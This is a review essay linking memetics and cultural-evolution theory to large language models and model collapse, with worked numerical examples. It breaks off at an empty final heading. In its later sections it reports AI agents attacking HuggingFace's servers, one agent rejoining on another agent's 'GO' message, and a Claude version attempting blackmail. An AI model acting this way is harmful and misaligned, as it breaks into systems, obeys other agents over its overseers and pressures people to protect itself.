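# Large language models in cultural evolution: machine culture, cultural technologies, model collapse and memes

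## Memes, cultural evolution and transmission chains

Cultural evolution is change over time in what the members of a population know, believe, make and do, insofar as they learn these things from one another. Researchers who study it borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology to work out how small events in many separate lives add up to change in a whole population. Since 2023 some of them have applied the theory to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from text that people wrote, pass parts of it on in altered form, and increasingly learn from text that other models produced. The consequences depend partly on whether people copy or rebuild what they learn from one another, a question that predates the models.

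### A recipe in a village

Culture is commonly defined as the body of information that passes from individual to individual through social learning rather than genes (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*). Social learning is learning influenced by observing others or what they have made. A single piece of this information, such as a belief, skill, word or design, is called a cultural trait.

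Bread recipes in a village show variation if some households rest the dough overnight and others for an hour. Transmission happens when a son learns the habit by watching his mother, or a neighbour learns it from a recipe card in her kitchen. If villagers who have tasted both loaves prefer to learn from the overnight bakers, the long rest becomes more common through selection. If the loaves are equally good, but the woman who taught half the street happened to use the short rest, the short rest spreads by drift, which is change that comes from chance in who copies whom and not from any advantage. Drift matters most in small populations, where one such accident can change which habit is most common.

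Recipes can also change because people adjust them before passing them on. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped turn cultural evolution into a mathematical subject in the 1980s, called this guided variation. If every baker in a village finds a recipe too salty, cuts the salt, and passes on the new version, the village's recipes all become less salty, even though nobody chose between rival versions and the change was not random. Acerbi and Mesoudi stress that guided variation, unlike selection, does not need existing variety, so it works even where everyone starts out the same.

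### Dawkins's memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) proposed in *Memes*, the closing chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, that culture has its own counterpart of the gene. The rest of the book had argued that genes matter in evolution because they are replicators. A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself and whose features affect how many copies it leaves. Dawkins thought that a second kind of replicator had appeared on Earth with human imitation. He named it the meme, a unit of culture that spreads from brain to brain as people copy it. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots.

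Dawkins looked for the same three qualities in successful memes as in successful genes. Longevity, the lifetime of a single copy, matters little, since the copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in one singer's head dies with the singer. Fecundity, the number of further copies, matters much more, and Dawkins suggested ways to estimate it, such as counting citations of a scientific idea or sales of a style of shoe. Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" about copying fidelity, the closeness of each copy to the last, because a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it. This looks more like constant mutation and blending than like the all-or-nothing inheritance of genes.

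Dawkins's distinctive claim was that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has simply because it is "advantageous to itself". Biologists had previously tried to explain religion or ritual by some advantage to the people who practised it, or to their genes. A gene for celibacy would soon die out, but a rule of celibacy could spread if unmarried priests had more time and attention for teaching the young, including teaching them the rule.

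The notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene* give a simple example. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne", although the change doesn't benefit the singers. Dawkins guessed that the hiss and the hard *k* of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so children who are still learning the song pick up the wrong words. By the same reasoning, a short, catchy instruction could replace a better recipe.

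Dawkins was tentative about all this, and wrote in the same notes that he was unsure whether human culture meets the conditions for Darwinian selection at all. His aim had been to reduce the importance given to the gene. Later memeticists made stronger claims. In *Gene and Meme*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2018) defines the meme as "that which is imitated" and holds that information inevitably evolves wherever there is copying with variation and selection.

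### The case against copying

The most obvious difficulty with memes is deciding what counts as one, and Dawkins raised it in the original chapter when he asked how many memes a symphony contains if a tune is one meme. He answered that a meme is any piece distinctive and memorable enough to spread on its own, like the phrase from Beethoven's Ninth that a radio station used as its call sign. For a scientific theory, he took the meme to be the core shared by everyone who understands the theory, and excluded the differences between their versions. But if a meme is by definition the part that people share, no observation could ever show that they copy it badly.

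In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2000) argued that two people may have closely similar versions of a cultural item, and a chain of causes may lead from one version to the other, without the second person having copied the first. In contagious laughter, for example, one person's laugh sets off a similar laugh in another, but the second person already knew how to laugh and needed only a trigger. Memeticists had cited long-lived traditions as proof that copying must be accurate, but Sperber argued that the stability of traditions itself needed explaining.

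*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014), the source of the laughter example, gives several others. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but not its meaning, because meanings can't be observed. When she hears someone call a terrier a dog, she has to work out that the word also covers poodles but not cats. A student taking notes in a lecture corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake from what she already knows. An experienced cook adapts someone else's recipe to his own taste from the start, though a child learning to tie her shoelaces does well to imitate every move.

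If many learners fill the gaps in similar ways, their versions will drift toward the same few forms, even when each learner copies imprecisely. Sperber calls these forms attractors. Acerbi and Mesoudi give the example of Cinderella. No two narrators use the same words, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur, perhaps because they are easy to remember. In the village, a cook who hears that the dough should rest "for a good while" may well leave it overnight to avoid baking at midnight.

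### Selection without faithful copying

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) granted, for the sake of argument, the premises of Sperber and his allies that ideas are rarely discrete and that learners rebuild them inaccurately. They then showed with three mathematical models that these premises do not rule out cultural evolution by selection. They returned to the argument with Richerson in a 2008 paper on five misunderstandings about cultural evolution.

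Henrich and Boyd's first model shows how a continuous trait can behave like a discrete unit. A resting time could in principle take any value, but memory pulls odd values, such as three hours and forty minutes, toward round ones. Real traditions sometimes cluster in this way. Henrich and Boyd cite share-cropping contracts in Illinois, the great majority of which give the landowner either half or two-thirds of the crop. Once people have clustered around two values, the trait behaves as if it were discrete, and even a weak tendency to learn from one cluster determines which value spreads. In a simulation with 200 people and a pull ten times as strong as that tendency, the population closely followed the standard equation for replicators. Strong attractors, which Sperber had offered as a reason to give up gene-like models, can therefore make those models more accurate. The result requires at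 least two attractors, because with only one, everybody ends up with the same value and selection has no variation to act on.

The second model deals with errors. Suppose the whole village begins with the overnight rest, each baker learns from one other baker, and each act of learning has a 10% chance of changing the right version to the wrong one, but never the reverse. The chance that the recipe survives ten learners intact is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. After thirty learners it is about 4%.

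If each learner instead looks at five bakers, adopts the version most of them use, and then errs 10% of the time, as before, mistakes no longer accumulate. When 90% of the village has the recipe right, at least three of five randomly chosen bakers have it right 99.1% of the time. After the learners' own errors, 0.9 × 0.991, or 89.2%, of the new generation has it right. Further rounds bring the figure down to about 89%, where it stays.

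Henrich and Boyd place the error earlier, when the learner observes what each of the five bakers does. Following the majority then cancels most of the misreadings, so the same 10% error rate leaves about 99% of the village correct. In one of their own examples, learners misread each person 20% of the time but observe ten people, and the error for the whole population is at most about 2%.

However, the rule protects whatever is common, whether or not it is right. In the 89% version of the example, if fewer than about 58% of the bakers start with the overnight rest, the rule ends up favouring the mistake and the overnight rest disappears. A large village that starts well above 58% will keep the overnight rest, but a small one could fall below that share through drift.

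The third model does away with exact copies. Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled baker, and the typical learner falls short by an amount α. Results also vary, with a spread β, so that now and then someone does better than the master by luck. The average skill of the village, z, then changes in each round by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill builds up if the second term outweighs the first. When α is five times β this takes more than about 83 learners, and when it is seven times β, more than about 615. No two loaves are ever quite alike, but a bigger crowd of poor imitators contains more lucky ones, and the next round learns from the best of them. Henrich has used the same reasoning to explain why Tasmanian technology grew simpler over the last 8,000 years, after a sudden fall in the number of people. The model is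 generous to learners in one respect, since it assumes that they can all tell who the best baker is and all have access to that person.

These results concern logic, and Henrich and Boyd say that how accurately people learn is an empirical question. The two camps now disagree less than they did, but they still disagree. Claidière and colleagues accept that learning from several people can cancel errors, but they regard selection as a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi see no real conflict. They put baby names, which parents pick ready-made from an existing stock, near one end of a scale and Cinderella near the other. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, replies that a difference remains, because people pass on culture largely through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, and none of these needs to have faithful reproduction as its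 function. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) makes a more radical criticism. It rejects the choice between discrete and continuous ideas altogether, arguing that the brain spreads each idea over many neurons that respond to tiny features.

### Bartlett's method

Psychologists could observe how traits change in transmission long before anyone spoke of memes. In the 1932 book *Remembering*, the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which people recalled the same material repeatedly or passed it from one person to the next. The chapter on the second method, titled *Experiments on Remembering* (2010) in Cambridge University Press's online edition, starts from the observation that several influences on an individual's memory are social in origin.

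Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compares the transmission chain to the game of broken telephone. The first participant receives a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. Because each person learns only from the one before, the experimenter can see at which step a detail drops out, changes or appears. Bartlett found that stories lose detail as people retell them. They also take on features of the participants' own culture, according to *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a page in the manual of Dallinger, a program for running such experiments online. People preserve familiar material better. Over five retellings, they preserved the urban legend of the Vanishing Hitchhiker better than "The War of the Ghosts", the unfamiliar folk tale that Bartlett had used.

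Later researchers replaced stories with material they could measure. In a common design, described in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, the first participant tries to memorise a miniature language of random labels for pictures, and the next has to learn whatever the first one reproduced. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews chains in which languages acquired structure, colour vocabularies converged on patterns found across cultures, and sung melodies took on musical form. When people passed on mathematical relationships, the chains tended to end with a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person saw, according to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. Psychologists explain this by an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some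 conclusions over others that fit the same data. Each learner shifts the answer slightly toward the preferred one, and these shifts accumulate along the chain. The theory of this process is called iterated learning.

Transmission chains do not always distort what they pass on. Chimpanzees pass on solutions to a task faithfully enough to keep a tradition going, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of the field. Copying and reconstruction can also occur within one performance. In the experiment reported in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, learners practised a sequence of notes until they had played it correctly ten times in a row. This fixed the order of the notes, but the timing could still change from one generation of players to the next.

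A chain with one learner at each step also probably exaggerates how much a real community would lose, because it lacks the majority of five that preserved the village recipe, and so nothing offsets the learner's bias. Li and colleagues note that in experiments with larger groups, the shape of the network and people's choice of whom to learn from strongly affect what survives.

### Where memetics and later theory differ

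Four questions divide memetics from the theories that followed it.

Memetics needs a unit of culture, however loosely Dawkins defined its boundaries, but Henrich and Boyd's account of cultural evolution does not. They point out that geneticists successfully modelled traits such as height without reference to separate genes, and that 19 of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book already treated cultural traits as continuous quantities.

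Theories of cultural evolution differ in how faithful they require copying to be. For a meme to behave like a gene, most single acts of copying must succeed. Henrich and Boyd require only that the population as a whole keep its traits from one generation to the next, which is possible even when individuals copy inaccurately. Sperber expects low fidelity in most acts of learning and attributes cultural stability to attractors.

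Theories of cultural transmission differ on what the learner contributes. In Dawkins's account, learners mostly provide the limited time and memory that memes compete for, and they occasionally make mistakes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich add that learners judge whom to learn from and which version to adopt. Sperber's school holds that learners supply a good part of the content.

Accounts of cultural evolution differ on whose benefit explains why a trait spreads. In memetics, a trait can spread because it benefits the meme itself. Henrich and Boyd give more weight to the people involved. Learners attend to the skilled and successful, so useful traits tend to spread, and natural selection probably favoured following the majority because it made social learning more reliable. On the attractor account, a trait can spread without benefiting anyone. The extra words in "Auld Lang Syne" fit this account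 about as well as they fit Dawkins's, because a child who fills in "sake" from the loudest sounds in a room full of singers is rebuilding the line rather than copying it.

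## Two theoretical accounts: machine culture and cultural technologies

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is now changing variation, transmission and selection, the three processes of cultural evolution, all together. Earlier developments also affected each process. In Europe between 1300 and 1600, gunpowder from China added variation, printing changed transmission, and renewed interest in classical ideas changed selection. The paper defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. These machines include language models, game-playing programs, image generators and the recommendation software of social media.

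### How machines enter cultural evolution

Machines add variation partly by searching further than a person can. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a win. No person could play that many games, so people start from what earlier players worked out, which also narrows the strategies they explore. AlphaGo Zero was not limited in this way because it learned nothing from human games.

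Other machines recombine what people have already made. Asked for an armchair in the shape of an avocado, the image generator DALL·E combined two things that rarely appear together. Language models might do this on a far larger scale, because they learn from hundreds of billions of words, many written by communities that never read one another's work.

A language model transmits culture like a book, because it stores cultural traits, and like a teacher, because a learner can question it. Brinkmann and colleagues expect this combination to reduce drift, and people have already used models to help revive dying languages. But models perform poorly in languages with little training text, and a speaker who relies on one for copy-editing could lose turns of phrase that the model never learned.

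Machines have different biases from people, so they might preserve some traits that people tend to lose. This difference can also destroy information when a trait passes between a person and a machine.

People compress much of what they pass on. A student can learn a scientific theory but could never memorise the observations it summarises. Machines can take in far more raw data, so Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that people may pass on some knowledge as data, with less theory. They give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists might put more effort into collecting structures for such programs to learn from and less into refining theories of how atoms interact.

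Machines select when they rank posts, films or people for a user to see. The "who to follow" suggestions on X, formerly Twitter, mostly benefited users who were already the most popular. People also select machines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of a model's answers, and training makes answers of that kind more common. Raters can make a model more helpful this way, but they may also reward it for agreeing with them or for telling appealing myths. Buyers choose whole models by cost and usefulness.

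Brinkmann and colleagues offer their table of these effects as "tentative conjectures", and several entries include opposite outcomes. Machines may help people take part in creative work or crowd them out, and may amplify existing biases or reduce them. Almost any finding would fit such entries, so the framework is more useful as a list of things to measure than as a falsifiable theory. The effects are also hard to measure because nobody knows how culture would have changed without the algorithms. The best evidence so far comes from Go, where professional play improved abruptly after AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

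The framework also implies two opposite risks. One is that culture could become more uniform if a few companies' models dominate and increasingly learn from machine-written text. Model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained on model output, would make this worse. The other is a "Tower of Babel", in which each person's model fits its user's opinions so closely that people no longer share a picture of the world. Both could happen at once, since one company's model can flatter each of its users differently.

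### Libraries, prices and large models

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) start instead by asking what kind of thing a large model is. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, Alison Gopnik a psychologist who studies how children learn, Cosma Shalizi a statistician and James Evans a sociologist. They argue that models belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that the debate about whether models are becoming superintelligent agents is misconceived.

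All technologies are cultural in the loose sense that people learn them from one another. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, reserves the term "cultural technology" for one that changes how culture itself gets passed on, as writing and sound recording did. A social technology, such as a market, condenses information about many people so that they can coordinate. A buyer who knows the price of a product can ignore nearly everything about how it was made. Such summaries are lossy, so nobody can recover the full detail from them, and the missing detail can be important. Before 2008, according to Farrell and colleagues, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

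A large language model does for text roughly what prices do for an economy. It assigns a probability to any sequence of words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to make its training texts as probable as possible. A user's prompt then supplies the opening words, and the model draws the rest from the probabilities it has learned. Most prompts never appeared in the training texts, so the model has to treat some contexts as similar to others. Shalizi calls this smoothing, and it explains both why models can answer new questions and why they lose information.

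Suppose a model has learned from 990 recipes for wheat bread, in which the dough rests overnight, and ten for rye bread, in which it rests for an hour. If the model treats the two breads as interchangeable, it will recommend the overnight rest 99% of the time for both, which makes it right 99% of the time for wheat but only 1% of the time for rye. A real model would probably distinguish breads this obviously different, but it must ignore some distinctions, and ignoring the rare ones adds the fewest errors.

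Farrell and colleagues say large models have an "intrinsic tendency" to be most accurate about what is common in their data. They connect this tendency to the sociologist Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform. They contrast Weber with John Stuart Mill, who thought trade would acquaint people with other ways of living, and suggest that several models with different perspectives could preserve more variety by debating one another. The two accounts largely agree on this point, though Farrell and colleagues give a clearer reason to expect uniformity by default.

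Farrell and colleagues argue that large models lack capacities that intelligent agents, including animals, have. Such agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and form new goals. Cultural technologies depend on people with these capacities, because without innovation there would be nothing worth imitating. Large models, on this view, only sample from patterns in what people have made. They state falsehoods fluently because they have no conception of truth, and "scaling" (adding data and computing power to current designs) will not change that. Farrell and colleagues grant that some artificial system could one day have the missing capacities, since human brains already do.

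Gopnik's evidence comes from children. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), she describes her two-year-old son trying to eat a whole avocado with a spoon. He got very little of it into his mouth, and he banged the avocado, picked it up, turned it over and tried again. Gopnik regards this as experimenting, which in her view systems built from text do not do. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she said that four-year-olds were "incredibly good" at tasks that require a new idea, adults less so and large models "terrible".

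### Proofs that were in no library

Cowen objected in the same interview that the argument overlooked reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and could already prove some theorems. Gopnik replied that the training text also contains patterns of reasoning, so a model could pick up the steps people take to solve mathematical problems and repeat them elsewhere, like a child who has learned a formula for multiplication. When Cowen pointed out that models beat most economists at problems he had just invented, she asked whether models would ever produce a new insight into economics, and said time would tell.

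Mathematics provided a hard test within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

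Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given value can differ from a known estimate. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. The proof is 17 million lines long, and within a day independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers.

The proof was not in any library, so models can evidently do more than retrieve known results. It is harder to say how much credit the model deserves. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That suggestion counts against describing the work as a gifted mathematician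 using a very good library, as a defender of the cultural-technology account could, because a library does not suggest missing steps.

The proof also fits the conjecture in *Machine culture* that machines would produce solutions "culturally alien" to people, which looked far-fetched in 2023. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) recounts that Alpöge tried to turn the code into a proof people could read, but gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" after more than 250,000 pages. For now, the argument is a cultural trait that only machines can use in full. Mathematicians can pass on the file and the knowledge that the hypothesis is true, but not the reasons, because nobody has yet compressed them into something a person could learn.

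A few weeks before the Riemann proof, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) replied to the earlier results in *The Economist* with *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They draw on the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which is restless and belongs to living people, and intellect, the knowledge that people have fixed in writing. A brilliant mathematician need not start from scratch with each intuition, because she can combine other people's insights from distant parts of what Barzun called the house of intellect. In their view, language models compress all of this knowledge and can connect distant parts of it on demand. They compare the models with the illiterate epic singers of 1930s Yugoslavia, who recited for hours without a memorised text by recombining stock heroes, fights and phrases.

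This reply explains well where a machine's proof gets its ingredients, but it also describes the human mathematician as assembling inherited ideas, which weakens the distinction between the two. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise treat recombination as central to human invention. If combining old ideas counts as innovation when people do it, there must be some further reason to call it mere retrieval when a machine does it. Shalizi and Farrell still credit the mathematician with intuition, which may be that reason, but they give no test for distinguishing an intuition from Claude's late suggestion.

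Gopnik kept to her position in a July 2026 essay, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, which is built around stories of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem is the clay servant of Jewish legend that escapes its maker's control. In the folktale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from stones, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. She had used both stories in the talk that the John Templeton Foundation reported, presenting the golem as the wrong picture of AI and the soup as the right one. Asked there what would change her mind, she named a system that could explore the external world by itself and revise its views as a result. A proof in Lean doesn't meet that standard, because the program explores a formal system rather than the external world. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore count against the claim that models cannot innovate,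 but they don't settle whether models can learn from the physical world as a small child does.

### From imitation to trial and error

Brinkmann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AlphaGo could find moves foreign to human culture because it learned by trial and error, whereas language models mainly learn to reproduce what people have written. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised the champion. The program estimated the chance of a human player making that move at one in 10,000.

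Reinforcement learning blurs this contrast because it changes what training rewards. Training a model only to predict text rewards output that resembles human writing. Developers can then train the model on problems whose answers a computer can check, which rewards correct answers whether or not anyone would have written them.

Suppose only one unusual approach solves a problem, and the model tries it once in 1,000 attempts because human authors rarely used it. In 100,000 attempts, the model will succeed about 100 times. Training that reinforces those successes makes the approach more common each round, until it can become the usual one. In terms of cultural evolution, the model inherits its first variants from people, and a checker then selects among them.

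Like a language model, AlphaGo began by imitating a large database of human games and only afterwards improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero, which began without human games, is a worse comparison. Brinkmann and colleagues anticipated some of this when they noted that reinforcement learning was already improving generative AI. Shalizi similarly observed in a 2025 footnote that developers need not match the distribution of the training text and could deliberately teach a model a different one, and he thought the possibilities "huge". If so, faithful reproduction on average describes the start of training better than the finished model.

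The method needs a reliable way to judge results. A computer can check a proof, a program or a game of Go, but not the taste of bread or the fairness of an essay on Weber. In such fields developers still depend largely on human raters, who reward what people already like, so the old contrast between AlphaGo and language models is more accurate there.

### Whether a technology can be an agent

"Technology" and "agent" describe different aspects of a thing, though Farrell and colleagues present them as rival descriptions. "Cultural technology" refers to what something does for the people who learn through it, and "agent" to what it can do itself. A schoolteacher, for example, transmits arithmetic and also has plans of her own. Brinkmann and colleagues see no contradiction in describing generative AI as both a product of culture and a creator of it.

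Shalizi wrote in 2025 that worrying about runaway models made as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He argued that models had no goals, even in the way that a thermostat does. A thermostat has a goal only in that it registers the temperature and acts to return it to a set point. By 2026, he and Farrell were describing agents that issue commands to other programs, receive the results and adjust what they do next. Unlike a card catalogue, such an agent has at least as much of a goal as a thermostat does.

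Some of those commands have done damage. Shalizi and Farrell discuss an attack by OpenAI's agents on HuggingFace's servers. One agent had stopped, apparently after recognising what it was taking part in, but rejoined when another sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell explain this as a change of role, since the models have learned from every kind of story and can switch characters. This explanation may be right and could help developers prevent another attack. But breaking into a server is a real action whatever story prompted it, and the people responsible for the server need to plan for such agents as they would for any other intruder.

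The comparison with earlier technologies is more useful for questions about money and institutions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants, whom the chatbot's owner doesn't need to pay. Print eventually acquired editors, peer review and libel law because people fought for them. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to need similar restraints, and their argument doesn't depend on the models being passive.

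### The two accounts beside memetics

Neither account relies on a unit like the meme. Brinkmann and colleagues speak of cultural traits, but a trait can be a move in Go, an idea or a picture, and their framework depends little on where one trait ends and the next begins. Farrell and colleagues work with statistical patterns that run across whole collections of text. Shalizi comes nearest to memetics when he says that models have learned nearly all of our formulas, templates, tropes and stereotypes. A trope that recurs in thousands of stories has spread much as a tune does, although a model infers it from all the stories together and doesn't have to copy it from any one of them.

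That difference also affects what counts as fidelity. A language model that reproduces no single text exactly fails Dawkins's test, but it can still use words and phrases about as often as its sources did, which is closer to the population-level fidelity that Henrich and Boyd require. Farrell and colleagues expect even this looser fidelity to fail for rare material. Brinkmann and colleagues expect machines to preserve well-documented knowledge better than people do, but to erode languages and customs that left little text.

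The two accounts disagree most about what the machine contributes as a learner. Brinkmann and colleagues hold that it can contribute its own discoveries and biases, while Farrell and colleagues attribute discovery to people. Yet smoothing is an inductive bias, because it determines how a model fills the gaps in its training data, much as prior knowledge does for Sperber's learners. Shalizi credits Sperber with teaching him that culture alternates between public forms, such as spoken words, and private mental content. He accepts that models handle the public forms but denies that the models have any beliefs behind those forms.

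Both accounts treat people and companies as the ones who benefit when a trait spreads. Platforms promote whatever keeps users engaged, because engagement earns money, and distributors profit when they can get writers' work cheaply. Neither account uses Dawkins's idea that a trait might spread to its own advantage, but the idea fits one of Shalizi and Farrell's examples. When a version of Claude unexpectedly tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The behaviour served neither Anthropic nor its customers, but every news report of the incident put another copy of the story where later models might learn it.

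## Proofs and training experiments on model collapse

The output of today's models also reaches later ones more directly, because people post model-written text on the web, where developers gather training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, asked what happens if this continues for many generations. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data, so that later models misperceive reality. In early collapse, models lose the rare content in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

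Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error, which can add up over the generations. Statistical approximation error arises because any finite sample can miss parts of the distribution. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data.

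### Losing a recipe by chance

Sampling error is enough to cause collapse without the other two. Suppose one bread recipe in 1,000 uses saffron. A model learns the share of every recipe perfectly and then writes 1,000 recipes, which are the only training data for the next model. Each new recipe has a 0.999 chance of not being the saffron one, so the chance that saffron is missing from all of them is

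0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If saffron is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

This is the Wright–Fisher model, geneticists' standard description of drift. Each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the old one, and no variant has any advantage, so saffron's average share across chains stays at one in 1,000. But any single chain stops changing only when one recipe has replaced all the others. To keep the average the same, saffron must, on average, take over in one chain out of 1,000 and vanish from the rest. An item's chance of taking over therefore equals its original share, and Shumailov and colleagues derive the same rule for models.

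Overall variety disappears much more slowly. The chance that two randomly chosen recipes differ falls by a fraction 1/M each round, where M is the number of recipes, so with 1,000 recipes it takes about 690 rounds to halve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the time to total collapse is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. Since people have published roughly a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words), they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

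By that calculation, rare content is still at risk. An item expected to appear once in the sample has a 37% chance of being lost in the first round, however large the sample is. With a larger sample, the items that face this risk are rarer ones. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) give a similar explanation for why drift affects rare words most in human languages.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved what happens when someone fits a bell curve to data, draws a sample of fixed size from it, fits a new curve to the sample, and repeats this indefinitely. The spread of the curve shrinks to zero with probability 1, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre of the curve wanders, not because the spread shrinks. A few runs of this process in which the centre wanders extremely far also dominate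 the expected distance. In a typical run, the centre moves less and less as the spread shrinks, and eventually settles.

### Church towers and jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in language models using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next word, so lower is better. Training on wikitext2 reduced the model's perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They trained each later generation on text that the previous one had generated as continuations of the original passages. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

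Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original data. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of it, performance worsened only slightly, and average perplexity stayed at about 42 or below. Even without that 10%, the models scored much better than the untrained model's 115, so they had kept a good part of what the first generation learned. Their writing could still be absurd. A ninth-generation model given a passage about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

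Drift explains only part of this result. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common phrases from the start. Later models also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced, which drift does not explain because sampling alone can only remove existing variants.

### Learners with a bias

The drift model assumes that the learner perfectly copies whatever it has seen. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied learners who have expectations. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing any, and updates these probabilities based on what it hears. The paper proves that if each learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, the chance that a learner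 speaks a given language will, in the long run, equal that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain of learners started with.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner's prior gives A a probability of 75%. Each learner hears one sentence, which points to the speaker's true language 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner taught by a B speaker ends up speaking A 32.1% of the time, and a learner taught by an A speaker ends up speaking B 10.7% of the time. The two kinds of change balance when the probability of A is

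32.1 / (32.1 + 10.7) = 75%

which is the prior again. A chain that starts with B has about a 70% chance of speaking A after only five learners. Longer lessons would slow the change, but the end point would be the same.

If learners instead always choose the most likely language, a strong preference for A can permanently eliminate B. With a prior of 95% for A, one sentence that points to B is too little evidence, so every learner chooses A. This is a reason to suspect that beam search, which also favors likely outputs, contributed to the collapse in the OPT experiment.

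A prior can also restore options that chance has removed, because it gives some probability to options the learner has never seen. *Words as alleles* (Reali and Griffiths, 2010) connected Bayesian learners to geneticists' models of drift. Experiments with people have also supported the theory. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), chains of learners ended in a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person saw.

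A bias towards simplicity could ruin a language, since the easiest one to learn uses a single word for everything. Human languages are instead compositional. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) defines this as building the meaning of a complex expression from the meanings of its parts. In 2015, Kirby and other colleagues showed that chains of learners produce degenerate languages if they only have to learn them. Structure survives if people must also use the language to communicate, because listeners can't tell what a speaker means by a word used for everything.

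Smith, Kirby, Guo and Griffiths (2024) applied this work to language models in a letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. A model trained on an earlier model's text is a learner in a transmission chain, so its biases should accumulate. On this view, self-trained models degrade because their text must be easy to learn but need not communicate anything.

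### Testing the theory on language models

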